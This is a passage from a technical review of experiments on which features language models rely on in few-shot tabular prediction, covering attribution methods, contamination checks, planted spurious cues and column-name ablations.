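The simplest method is permutation, in which the experimenter shuffles one column's values among the query rows, leaves the example rows alone, and measures how much accuracy falls. In the diabetes table, shuffling glucose gives about half of the patients a glucose status that no longer fits their label. The accuracy of a model that relies on glucose falls to about 50%, while that of a model that relies on clinic site doesn't change. This works even when the two features agree on every original row, because shuffling creates rows where they disagree. Shuffling can also create impossible rows, such as a pregnant man, and the model's answers on those may mean little.

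SHAP divides a single prediction among the columns. It starts from the average prediction with every value hidden, reveals the values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over orders. Since a language model needs a complete row, the method fills hidden cells with values from other rows. Take the query patient with a glucose of 149 at the North clinic, and suppose the model gives these probabilities of diabetes:

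| Values revealed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Glucose | 0.85 |
| Clinic site | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Glucose adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.375. The value for clinic site is the average of −0.15 and −0.10, or −0.125. The two values sum to 0.25, which is the whole change from 0.50 to 0.75.

The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of columns, so programs usually sample a few. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four open-weight language models on three financial tables. It sampled four random orders and filled the hidden cells with values from five typical rows. For a loan table with 21 columns, this took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the model per explained row, or 110,000 for the sample of 250 rows. The diabetes design needs 800 calls for all four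 conditions with one set of examples.

AlMarri and colleagues gave the language models no example rows, so the SHAP values reflect what the column names and cell values suggested to the models. They compared these values with the SHAP values of LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. Averaged over the models, the two agreed on the direction of a column's effect for 55% to 60% of columns, where chance would give 50%. The language models therefore used the columns differently from LightGBM, but the comparison doesn't show which use would carry over to other companies or borrowers, because even an entirely spurious column can have a large SHAP value.

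### Classical models as mimics

Another approach is to look for a simple model that gives the same answers as the language model. If a decision tree did, one could read the features off the tree. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 252 configured classical models. Claude had no tools, and the column names were numbers. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6.

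In the first test, the model saw 60 labelled points in a plane and labelled 400 points on a grid. Across 20 patterns, such as rings, spirals and checkerboards, the algorithm that best imitated the model matched its labels on 91.6% of the grid. It was a Gaussian process with a fairly short length scale, the kind of learner that Akata and colleagues also found to resemble Qwen3 models. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example reached 91.0%. Algorithms like these use every column, according to how far apart two rows are on it, and don't single out one feature.

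On 11 datasets with more columns, no mimic agreed with the model on more than 64.8% of rows. Letting each mimic switch at random to the most common label, more often in wider tables, raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. Even this low agreement is not very informative, because the model's accuracy on these datasets was about 64%, so a classifier that was always right would have matched its answers about as often as the best mimic did.

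The model could still read wide tables. When Garnelo and Czarnecki put the correct label among up to 60 other columns, the model nearly always found and copied it. But its accuracy on ordinary predictions fell as the number of columns rose, which is a reason to keep tables narrow in an experiment on features. Adding a column with the correct label is also a useful check for such an experiment, because a model that fails to follow that column can't be expected to show a meaningful preference between glucose and clinic site.

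### Asking the model

The evidence suggests that asking a model which columns it used is a poor substitute for a test, though it is much easier.

Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to predict 40 points in each of their 20 patterns, explain its rule, and write the rule as a line of code. They then drew the regions that the code assigned to each class. In six patterns, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions were largely right but the rule described a different boundary, so the model cannot have been following it. In the other ten, neither matched. These ten are weaker evidence because a wrong rule might still describe wrong predictions correctly, and they judged the matches by eye. Running the code on the 40 points and counting how often it agreed with the predictions would show how well the stated rule describes them.

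AlMarri and colleagues compared the models' own accounts of how features affect predictions with SHAP values. They asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, then used the SHAP values to work out whether higher values of that feature raised or lowered the predicted probability. Agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B when it also gave a reason, and random answers would agree 33% of the time. These were small models from 2024. The question also asked about a feature's impact on the task rather than on the model's predictions, so a model could answer correctly about bankruptcy in general while its own predictions went the other way.

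*Self-Interpretability* (2025) finds, more favourably, that models' reports of their own preferences were accurate. The researchers fine-tuned models to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, with particular weights on each attribute. They estimated the weights from 5,000 choices and compared them with the weights that the models reported. They also asked the models the same questions before fine-tuning, to check that the reports did not simply repeat common opinion. Fine-tuned preferences may be easier to report than a rule that a model picks up from 16 rows in a prompt, and establishing that the reports were accurate still took thousands of choices.

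A model's written reasoning is no more direct a measure than the rule it states. Three of the five models tested by Ma and colleagues (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) return only summaries of their reasoning. A stated rule can still suggest hypotheses to test. If the rule includes body mass index, the next experiment can include rows where body mass index and glucose predict different labels.

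### Ruling out recall

Contamination undermines all of these measures, because a model that has memorised a table can recognise the row and recall its label. The well-known public Diabetes dataset would be a poor choice for the worked design. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found evidence that GPT-4 had memorised it, using four tests:

- The header test gives the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones, word for word.
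- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one nearly unique value, such as a measurement with many decimals, and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row and compares the success rate with that of always guessing the commonest beginning.

A model can't reproduce random measurements without having seen them, so reproducing them is strong evidence of memorisation. Failing to do so is only weak evidence against it, because a model may have memorised a table and still not reproduce it on request.

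Bordt and colleagues also altered digits that did not matter for the prediction, disguised names and identifiers, and reworded the columns. These changes lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points on average on datasets that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised, but made no clear difference on datasets they had not. GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic dataset fell from 96% to 82% once the digits and names were changed. On Diabetes, another memorised dataset, it fell only from 74% to 73%, so memorisation does not always raise accuracy.

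Garnelo and Czarnecki instead removed every example of one class and asked for the labels of rows from that class. A learner that relies on the examples never sees the missing label, and all their classical models scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on breast cancer and irises, and to a large extent for two others, so they excluded all four datasets. However, their standard prompt says that the labels are whole numbers starting from 0, so a model might guess the missing number because the new rows look unlike any example, without having memorised anything.

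A more direct method is to search the training data, where it is public. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training tables of TabuLa-8B and found a complete copy of a dataset on women in the labour force, on which the model had scored 99.6%. Removing exact duplicates would not have been enough, because the same records can appear elsewhere under different column names. The answers to some tasks also leak without any shared rows, for example when a model learns which dates fall on which weekday. For models with secret training data, *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes testing them with multiple-choice questions about variants of a dataset, and describes detecting contamination as an open problem.

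It is safest to use data that the model cannot have seen. Six of the 20 datasets used by Ma and colleagues were published after all five models had finished training, and the models did comparably well on them. Invented rows, as in the diabetes design, are even safer because nobody has published them. The model can still use what it has learned about glucose, which is the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

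### The noise floor

Changing column names also changes the text of the prompt, and language models react to changes that carry no information. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, asked GPT-4o-mini to predict a weighted sum of ten random numbers from ten examples. When they renamed the columns from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, the average error changed by 82%. Reversing the order of the examples raised the error by 69%, and it still rose by 44% when they added a sentence saying that the order had no meaning. An experimenter who renamed the columns "glucose" and "clinic" could easily mistake a shift of this size for the effect of domain knowledge.

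To separate this sensitivity from randomness, Liu and colleagues sent the same prompts twice. For each query row, they compared the difference between the two identical runs with the difference between the original and rewritten prompts. The second difference was significantly larger in nearly all settings. An experiment on features needs both repeated prompts and harmless rewrites to measure how much answers vary on their own and how much they change with any rewording.

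Newer models have the same problem. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) had models classify rows from ten datasets, mostly without example rows. GPT-6 Luna changed 13% of its answers when given the same request again and 23% when the columns were reversed. Qwen3.8-27B changed only 1% on an identical request but 15% with reversed columns. Macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, hardly changed for GPT-6 Luna and rose slightly for Qwen3.8-27B, because many of the changed answers cancelled out.

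The number of changed answers is a poor measure of the effect of domain knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues attached column names to the wrong values, Qwen3.8-27B changed 12% of its answers, compared with 20% when they shuffled the columns along with their names. But the wrong names lowered its score from 52 to 44, while the shuffling did not change it. The shuffling corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, whereas the wrong names caused more errors than they corrected.

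In the diabetes design, the share of answers that follow glucose has the same advantage, because changes in opposite directions cancel. To find its noise floor, the experimenter can reverse the column order, write the rows in another format, and replace "x1" and "x2" with other neutral codes. The added sentence needs its own control, such as a sentence of similar length about the clinics' opening hours. If these rewrites shift the share by up to 8 points, the 29 points gained from true names are well above the noise, but the 12 points from the added sentence are too close to it to rely on without testing more sets of examples.

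## Experiments that plant a misleading feature among the examples

In these experiments, researchers add a cue that matches the labels of the examples, break the match in the items that the model must classify, and measure how many answers change. Because they planted the cue, they know exactly where it predicts the label and where it doesn't, which is rarely true of real data. Researchers developed this method on text in 2022 and 2023 using models that are now obsolete, but experiments on tables have the same basic design.

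### Cue words in text

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in reviews and social media posts. Each prompt had four labelled examples. They picked one label, such as "negative", and added the same cue to the end of every example with that label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The negative examples then shared both an unfavourable opinion and the cue. Next, they added the cue to positive reviews and asked the model to label them. The model answers "positive" if it follows the opinion and "negative" if it follows the cue, so these reviews serve the same purpose as disagreement rows in a table.

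The experiment covered two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of the open-weight OPT model. On one set of film reviews, the common word cut GPT-2 large's accuracy from 63% to 22%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was mostly following this cue. The cue did little harm unless it appeared in both the examples and the test reviews. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in all but one case when only the examples contained it, and by less than 4 points when only the test reviews did.

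Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Their results for OPT, averaged here over four datasets, give that claim only partial support:

| OPT model (parameters) | Accuracy without the cue | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence | Accuracy left with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 51.9% |
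| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 57.1% |

With the word cue, the largest model lost about twice as much as any other, but the three smaller ones show no clear trend. With the sentence cue, the drop hardly depended on size. The two larger models started from a higher accuracy, so even after the drop they labelled more texts correctly than the two smaller ones. When the task was to extract a film director's name, the largest OPT model lost 6.6 points with a word cue and the smallest lost 15.6. GPT-2 large lost far more than GPT-2 base with the word cue, but GPT-2 base got only about half of the reviews right without any cue, so it had hardly learned the task. The evidence for the claim about size therefore comes mostly from one OPT model and one type of cue.

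The cue did the most harm at the end of each text and the least at a random position. A table column usually has the same place in every row, so by this result models should pick it up more easily than a word that moves around. Models also picked up writing style, such as Shakespearean or biblical English, as a sign of the label. Style is closer to the spurious features of real data than an added sentence is.

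More surprisingly, a cue did more harm when it appeared in one of the eight examples than when it appeared in four. A rule linking the cue to a label would account for only one example in the first case, because the others with that label lack the cue. The model may instead have copied the label of the example that most resembled the test review, since only one example had the same ending as the review.

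### Which feature a model prefers

Si and colleagues used 16 examples that fitted two features equally well, and treated neither feature as a mistake. In January 2023 they tested davinci, a GPT-3 model trained only to continue text, and text-davinci-002, a version trained further to follow instructions. Both models generally labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by length, final punctuation mark, capital letters or the presence of a word such as "food".

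This is more consistent with the OPT results than it may seem, because the largest OPT model still labeled about 71% of the texts correctly with the word cue. It too followed the meaning more often than the cue.

The models did not prefer meaning in every task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two sentences contain the same words, while text-davinci-002 used the logical relation between them. With online comments, neither model clearly preferred toxicity over features such as the religion or gender that a comment mentions. Because a model's preferences depend on the task and on its training, a result for one pair of features is weak evidence about another pair.

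Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature, such as length or topic. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words ("short" and "long"), stated the rule in an instruction, or added an explanation to each example ("The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1"). As a comparison, they replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended feature. The table gives the average share of answers that followed it:

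| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation with each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight examples that settle the question | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction did not help davinci, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For text-davinci-002, all three wordings worked better than the eight decisive examples.

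The last row is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. With the 10% label noise assumed for the diabetes table, eight decisive examples multiply the odds in favor of the intended feature by about 43 million. That would outweigh almost any prior, yet text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time.

Results also varied widely between features, which the averages do not show. In the task with pairs of sentences, meaningful label words raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed topic (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%. For length, meaningful label words lowered the share from 27.3% to 22.8%, while explanations raised it to 53.8%. It was generally easier to get models to follow features related to the meaning of the text than formal ones such as length.

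### Comparison with people and an ideal learner

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues gave ambiguous tasks to people and language models. Each item was a simple sentence with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The answer was X or Y, and only one of the features determined it. The researchers built six such tasks and tested each model on 720 prompts per condition.

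In one experiment, the prompt had only two examples, which differed in both features, so they did not show which feature defined the task. An instruction either named the relevant feature or left it out. When the instruction named it, people scored 100% on all but one task. Two GPT-3 models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, and the other models did poorly. When the instruction left the feature out, people and many models scored around 50%, as expected, except that people scored 100% on negation ("may" against "may not"). People evidently have strong priors about which features matter, and the models did not share them in this case.

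Another experiment used up to 20 examples in which the two features varied separately. An ideal learner guesses until the examples rule out one feature, and then makes no more mistakes. If the features are independent, each example after the first has an even chance of ruling one out, so five examples are enough 94% of the time. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner.

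Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the better models had been trained on ambiguous prompts, so they fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to outperform it on the first eight examples. A control model, fine-tuned the same way but on prompts in each of which only one feature varied, did not improve. Practice at choosing between features therefore seems to have caused davinci's improvement.

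In 2026, Filbry and colleagues found near-exact updating in three models with written reasoning. This suggests that the gap to the ideal learner has since narrowed, at least when the prompt supplies the probabilities. To settle whether the claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts holds for current models, researchers would need to run the same test on several sizes of one recent family.

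### Unrelated columns in a table

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, planted columns in a medical table. In their method, FeatLLM, GPT-3.5 writes rules and a linear model uses them to make predictions. The prompt contains a description of the task and the columns, a few labelled rows, and instructions to first consider, from general knowledge, how each column relates to the label, and then write ten rules for each class, such as "resting blood pressure below 140" for patients without heart disease. Each rule becomes a new yes/no column, and the linear model estimates its weight from the labelled rows. FeatLLM repeats this process 20 times and averages the predictions.

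The researchers took columns from Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, and attached them at random to the Heart dataset, which has 11 columns for predicting coronary artery disease. A heart patient might therefore be given an unrelated person's occupation or marital status. With eight labelled patients, FeatLLM lost less accuracy than the other methods as the number of planted columns grew, and only 1 to 2% of its rules used those columns. If GPT-3.5 had spread the rules evenly over all columns, about 8% would have used a planted column when there was one, and 31% when there were five.

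Han and colleagues attribute this to the step in which GPT-3.5 considers each column's relation to the disease. Removing that step lowered the average AUC on 13 datasets by 0.05 with four examples and by 0.015 with 16. This shows that the step helps when there are few examples, but those datasets had no planted columns, so the comparison did not test whether the step keeps spurious columns out.

The result was worse when the planted columns came from Myocardial, a dataset of heart attack patients. The share of rules that used them rose to 7–8%, FeatLLM's performance became unstable, and the other methods based on language models lost a lot of accuracy. The column names describe things that matter for heart disease, so domain knowledge led GPT-3.5 to use them, even though the values came from other patients and carried no information. Han and colleagues expect the problem to shrink with more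 examples, such as 64, because the linear model can then give useless rules a low weight.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data*, ran a similar test with a method called ProtoLLM, again on GPT-3.5. They added up to five columns from the Adult dataset to the Bank dataset, where the task is to predict whether a customer will take out a term deposit. Performance stayed stable with four labelled rows. Some of these columns may have been more plausible here than in the heart table, because age and education can matter for savings as well as income.

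But the labelled rows could not have misled GPT-3.5, because ProtoLLM never includes them in its prompts. The method prompts GPT-3.5 ten times for each column to get the values to expect in each class, and separately for the column's importance. It averages the ten values with those of the labelled rows to obtain a typical member of each class, and assigns a new row to the class whose typical member is nearest. With two labelled rows per class, only two of the twelve values in each average come from the labelled rows. A low importance score further reduces the effect of an irrelevant column. The stable result mostly reflects this design and does not show what a language model would do with labelled rows in its prompt.

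In another comparison, Wang and colleagues added the labelled rows to the prompts, and the average AUC over nine datasets fell from 0.770 to 0.716 with four examples and from 0.790 to 0.758 with 16. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied less on useful knowledge when it was given the rows. These tables had no planted columns, so it is unclear whether coincidental features caused the drop.

### Why an irrelevant column is an easy test

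A column from an unrelated dataset is easy to reject because its name has little to do with the task and its values rarely fit the labels. If an experimenter adds five columns of random numbers to a prompt with four ill and four healthy patients, the chance that at least one column perfectly separates the two groups is 13.5%. In most such prompts, even a learner without domain knowledge would therefore have some reason to reject all the planted columns.

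For a harder test, the experimenter can make the name more plausible, the values more predictive, or both. The diabetes table and the heart data give an example of each combination:

| | Name unrelated to the disease | Name related to the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | Adult columns in the heart data | Myocardial columns in the heart data |
| Values that match the labels | Clinic site | "Long-term glucose test ordered" |

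Domain knowledge can help with clinic site, but the example rows can't. The Myocardial columns are the opposite case, because their names mislead the model and more example rows would reveal this.

The most difficult column for a model to reject is one that has a plausible name and fits the examples perfectly. Suppose that doctors at the source hospital order a long-term glucose test only when they suspect diabetes. Whether a patient had the test would then predict the disease well, and the column's name would sound relevant. In a national screening programme where everyone has the test, the column would predict nothing. Both the example rows and general medical knowledge support using this column, so a model could reject it only if it knew how the hospital orders tests. The experiments with Adult and Myocardial columns do not cover this case, which is probably common in hospital records.

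How far accuracy falls also depends on the query rows. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the cue pointed to the wrong label every time, so a model that followed it completely would score 0%. A model that followed a column of random values would still score about 50% on two balanced classes. Accuracy on a table with random columns can therefore drop only slightly even when the model relies heavily on them, so researchers should also count the answers that follow the planted column.

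### One column against many

A spurious feature may occupy a single column, while a robust signal is often spread over many columns that each predict the label only weakly. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 on each case in separate tables. In the single-column case, the column was a copy of the label, and Claude nearly always found it among up to 60 others from the values alone.

The spread-out signal came from random projection, which replaces the original columns with new ones that are each a random weighted sum of the old. A single new column carries little information, but each additional one preserves more of the original table. As the number of columns grew, Claude was the only model to get worse, while eight classical configurations, including nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression, stayed level or improved.

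Garnelo and Czarnecki scaled the scores so that 0 is the accuracy of always giving the most common label and 1 is the accuracy of the best classical method on the original table. Claude lost about 0.09 on this scale for every ten columns. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label.

Some other property of the real datasets might have made the wide tables harder, so they repeated the test on their 20 two-dimensional patterns. They expanded the two coordinates of each point into as many as 64 columns, each a weighted sum of the two. The accuracy of the classical methods again stayed level or improved, while Claude's fell rapidly.

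Another experiment moved one class away from the other in all columns at once, until the two no longer overlapped. The classical methods then solved the task, but Claude closed only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common label and perfect accuracy, so noisy data was not its only problem. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference.

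These results suggest that a model might follow one spurious column even when a combination of robust columns fits the example rows better. They don't test this directly, because the copied column was also correct in the query rows and so was not spurious. Suppose that a spurious column gives the right label for 90% of source patients, and that nine robust columns each do so for 75%, with independent errors. A majority vote of the nine is right 95% of the time. Given enough rows, a learner that can combine columns can therefore predict the source labels better with the robust ones, but a learner that can only compare single columns will choose the spurious one because it is the most accurate.

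If the spurious column predicted the label perfectly in the examples, classical methods would be no safer than language models. A decision tree, for instance, would split on that column first.

The inference could be wrong for tables with real column names because names, unlike random sums, have meanings that could help a model find the few columns that matter. A model might also ignore a column because it reproduces the label exactly. An experimenter could test this by keeping the copied label in the example rows, filling that column with random values in the query rows, and varying the number of robust columns and whether the columns have names.

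The evidence also comes mainly from one model without tools. A model that can run code could fit a logistic regression instead of reading the table directly. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which develops foundation models for tables and so has an interest in showing that language models do badly at this task.

### Training a learner to ignore spurious features

The fine-tuning experiment by Tamkin and colleagues suggests that training can teach a model to choose between features. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a transformer to avoid spurious features. They trained small networks with 80 million parameters from scratch, mainly on photographs. A separate network had already converted each photograph into 768 numbers, so each example was much like a table row with unnamed columns.

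In the main task, the network had to tell land birds from water birds. The background (land or water) matched the bird in all but 10% of the examples in each class, so a prompt with 512 examples had about 51 mismatched ones. Unlike the eight diabetes patients, these examples contained evidence about which feature was right.

Conventional training, in which the query comes from the same source as the examples, failed in two ways. The network memorised the difference between the two kinds of bird and ignored the examples, so it did no better with 512 of them than with two. It also relied on the background and made more mistakes on birds in the unusual setting. Training did not discourage this, because the background was as helpful for the training queries as for the examples.

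To prevent memorisation, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for each prompt, so the network had to infer what each position meant from the examples. To discourage use of the background, they chose training queries in which bird and background were unrelated. A network that relied on the background in the examples would be wrong on half of these queries. They placed one such query after every example, so that each prompt gave practice with few examples as well as many, and blocked the network from using the queries as further examples.

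They compared the results by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst. With the remedy, the network beat two standard ways of training a classifier, including GroupDRO, which is designed to protect the worst group, at almost every number of examples. Copying the label of the nearest example still worked better when there were many examples. In a harder version, the researchers added a strong background signal to the 768 numbers, and the network beat all three methods at every number of examples. Tests on photographs of faces and on pairs of sentences showed the same failures and benefit from the remedy.

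The skill did not carry over to other spurious features. When the network trained on the original photographs was tested on the harder version, it got every bird in its usual setting right and every bird in an unusual setting wrong. It could still learn new tasks without spurious features, reaching 99.7% accuracy on pairs of bird species after 100 examples. But when the task was to identify the background, it scored only 58.5%, even with examples in which the bird gave no clue to the background. The network had apparently learned to discard this particular background rather than to detect which features are spurious.

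Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore trained another network on many tasks. They used photographs of 191 kinds of plants and animals, chose two kinds for each prompt, and created a new spurious feature by replacing some of the numbers representing a few members of one kind with those of the other. This network handled kinds it had never seen and beat the standard methods on the original bird task, but it failed completely on the harder version. Its performance held up until the added signal reached about 40% of the average size of the original numbers, so it could ignore spurious features only up to a moderate strength.

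Ordinary pretraining resembles the conventional method in that the words to predict come from the same document as the words before them. A feature that holds throughout a document helps prediction even if it would fail elsewhere. This may be one reason language models pick up planted cues, although results from small networks trained on photographs are only indirect evidence.

The remedy also requires someone to annotate the spurious feature in the training data, because researchers can't choose balanced queries from the examples alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that such annotations are generally necessary when all the data come from a single environment. In artificial tasks, researchers already know where the feature is because they planted it, but the network then learns to resist only the kinds of feature they thought to plant.

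## Experiments that hide, reveal or scramble column names

Planted columns show how easily a model goes wrong, but they do not isolate the effect of domain knowledge. To isolate it, researchers can change only the column names in the prompt and keep every number the same. If a language model's predictions change more than they would after harmless rewording, the most likely cause is knowledge the model associates with the names.

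Comparing a model's results on a table with real column names and with anonymised ones measures how much the names contribute. To find out how they contribute, researchers also need to test versions with wrong or unrelated names.

### Twenty scientific datasets

Between January and October 2026, Ma and colleagues made this comparison with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The 20 datasets come from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and urban transport. Each has 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 features. The label is always a number, such as the width of a tooth or the number of trips from a bike-share station in a day.

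Each prompt had up to 100 example rows and one query row, and the models answered without written reasoning or tools. The named version included the names of all features and the label. The anonymised version left out the feature names and called the label "target value". Both used the same rows in the same order, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five random selections of rows.

They scored the predictions by R², which compares a model's errors with those of always predicting the average:

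R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30, predictions of 12, 20 and 26 score 0.9. Predictions of 100, 200 and 300 are in the right order but score −566, because R² has no lower limit and falls sharply when predictions are on the wrong scale.

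These are the median scores over the 20 datasets, with the five language models pooled. TabPFN-3 is the model for tables that ignores names.

| Example rows | Anonymised | True names | Gain from names | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.422 | −0.335 | 13.087 | – |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 | 0.657 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 | 0.825 |
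| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 | 0.908 |

The gain from column names shrinks as rows are added. In the table, names seem to help about as much as doubling the number of rows. The score was higher for five rows with names than for ten without (0.346 against 0.311), almost the same for 25 with names as for 50 without, and higher for 50 with names than for 100 without.

With five rows, column names raised every model's R² by between 0.25 and 0.51. Names helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset and lowered R² by 0.02 to 0.18 in the other seven. Without names, the language models did worse than TabPFN with 25 or more rows and about as well with five or ten, so their lead over TabPFN with few rows came from the names.

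Names could not fully replace example rows. With names but no example rows, the models did worse than always predicting the average. Their predictions were also poorly correlated with the true values (median squared correlation 0.107), so being on the wrong scale was not their only problem. A model can guess the direction of an effect from a name like "fasting glucose", but it can infer little about the effect's size.

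CARTE, a pretrained model for tables, also takes column names as input, but it improved by only 0.004 to 0.025 when Ma and colleagues gave it the names. The language models evidently gained more because they had more knowledge related to the names.

### Wrong names and rescaled numbers

Names might help for dull reasons. They tell the model which field the data come from, and they hint at how large the numbers should be. Ma and colleagues tested this with three altered versions of the prompt, all with five example rows:

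| Version of the prompt | Gain over the anonymised version |
|---|---|
| True names | 0.343 |
| True names, rescaled numbers | 0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | −0.063 |

For the rescaled version, they multiplied each column, including the label, by its own undisclosed factor. Each factor was either a number between 5 and 31.6 or the reciprocal of one. A fasting glucose of 149 might become 1,490. They compared the results with those from an anonymised version that had the same rescaled numbers.

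About a third of the gain disappeared, presumably the part that came from knowing each quantity's typical size. This knowledge keeps predictions in a sensible range, but it doesn't help a model choose between glucose and clinic site. The remaining 0.234 is more relevant because it must come from something else, such as knowing which columns matter and in which direction.

The shuffled version matters most. It has the same numbers and words as the true version and the correct name for the label, so it points to the same subject, and only the pairing of names and values is wrong. If general hints about the subject were enough, shuffled names would have helped nearly as much as true ones.

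Even the remaining 0.046 seems to come from the label's name. Shuffled names improved R² by just 0.010 over a prompt that named only the label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Ma and colleagues used names from another field, which also replaced the label's name, they could not distinguish the results from those with anonymised names.

So the models needed to know what each number measured. A learner choosing between a robust and a spurious column needs the same information, because knowing that the table is about diabetes doesn't reveal which column holds the glucose readings.

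Shuffling column names can put "temperature" above a column of zeros and ones, and a model that detects such a mismatch may disregard all the names. The small effect of shuffled names therefore doesn't show how a model would treat a wrong but believable name.

### Between recall and learning

An older experiment avoided obvious mismatches. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all now obsolete, on three datasets: the admission chances of Indian graduate students, US medical insurance costs, and the prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. The prompts had one to three features and 10, 30 or 100 example rows.

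True column names consistently gave smaller errors than anonymised ones. The researchers then swapped the true names for unrelated ones that fitted the same values, for example replacing "smoker" with "married", since both are yes/no columns. The results were the same as with anonymised columns.

Nafar and colleagues also kept the true names and replaced the labels in the example rows with random numbers of a realistic size. This version gave the worst predictions of all, and they were worse with 100 random labels than with ten, so the models were not only recalling facts about insurance. They were not only learning from the rows either, because true names improved their predictions.

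They conclude that in-context learning lies on a range between recall and learning, and that more example rows move a model towards learning. The shrinking gain in the newer experiments fits this conclusion, which also implies that column names should offer the least protection when there are many rows from a misleading source.

Models often predicted poorly from recall alone. When the prompt gave the average and standard deviation of the label but no example rows, most predictions of admission chances were no better than always answering with the average. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little text about Indian applicants.

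### What carries the knowledge

Ma and colleagues found that most of the gain from column names came from the feature names. With five rows, the feature names alone raised the median R² by 0.334, while the label's name alone raised it by 0.063. Adding the label's name to the feature names raised it by only another 0.009. This makes sense if the feature names already indicate what the label is, as "fasting glucose", "insulin" and "family history of diabetes" would.

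Text values in the cells also give the model domain knowledge. Nine of the datasets contained values such as "male" and "female". When the researchers replaced these with neutral codes, column names improved R² by 0.274, and restoring the text values improved it by a further 0.214. In two datasets about 3D-printed parts, the text values added almost 0.5 and the column names less than 0.1. Hiding only the column names therefore understates the effect of domain knowledge.

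The benefit of feature names over neutral codes was also uneven. Adding the names raised the median R² by 0.305, from −0.006 to 0.299, but the typical gain was much smaller, and half of the 20 datasets gained 0.10 or less. Some datasets had little room for improvement, such as one on the torsional strength of structures, which already scored 0.855 without names. In others, the names meant little, as with the technical descriptors of molecules in the drug solubility datasets.

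Ma and colleagues also tried telling the models to use the names. An instruction to treat feature names as informative added 0.014 with five rows. A longer instruction to also think about causal relations between the features and the label added less than 0.001. The models seem to have used the names without being told to.

However, these instructions contained no facts about the subject, so their failure is weak evidence that factual statements, such as the one about the South clinic's diabetes service, would also fail.

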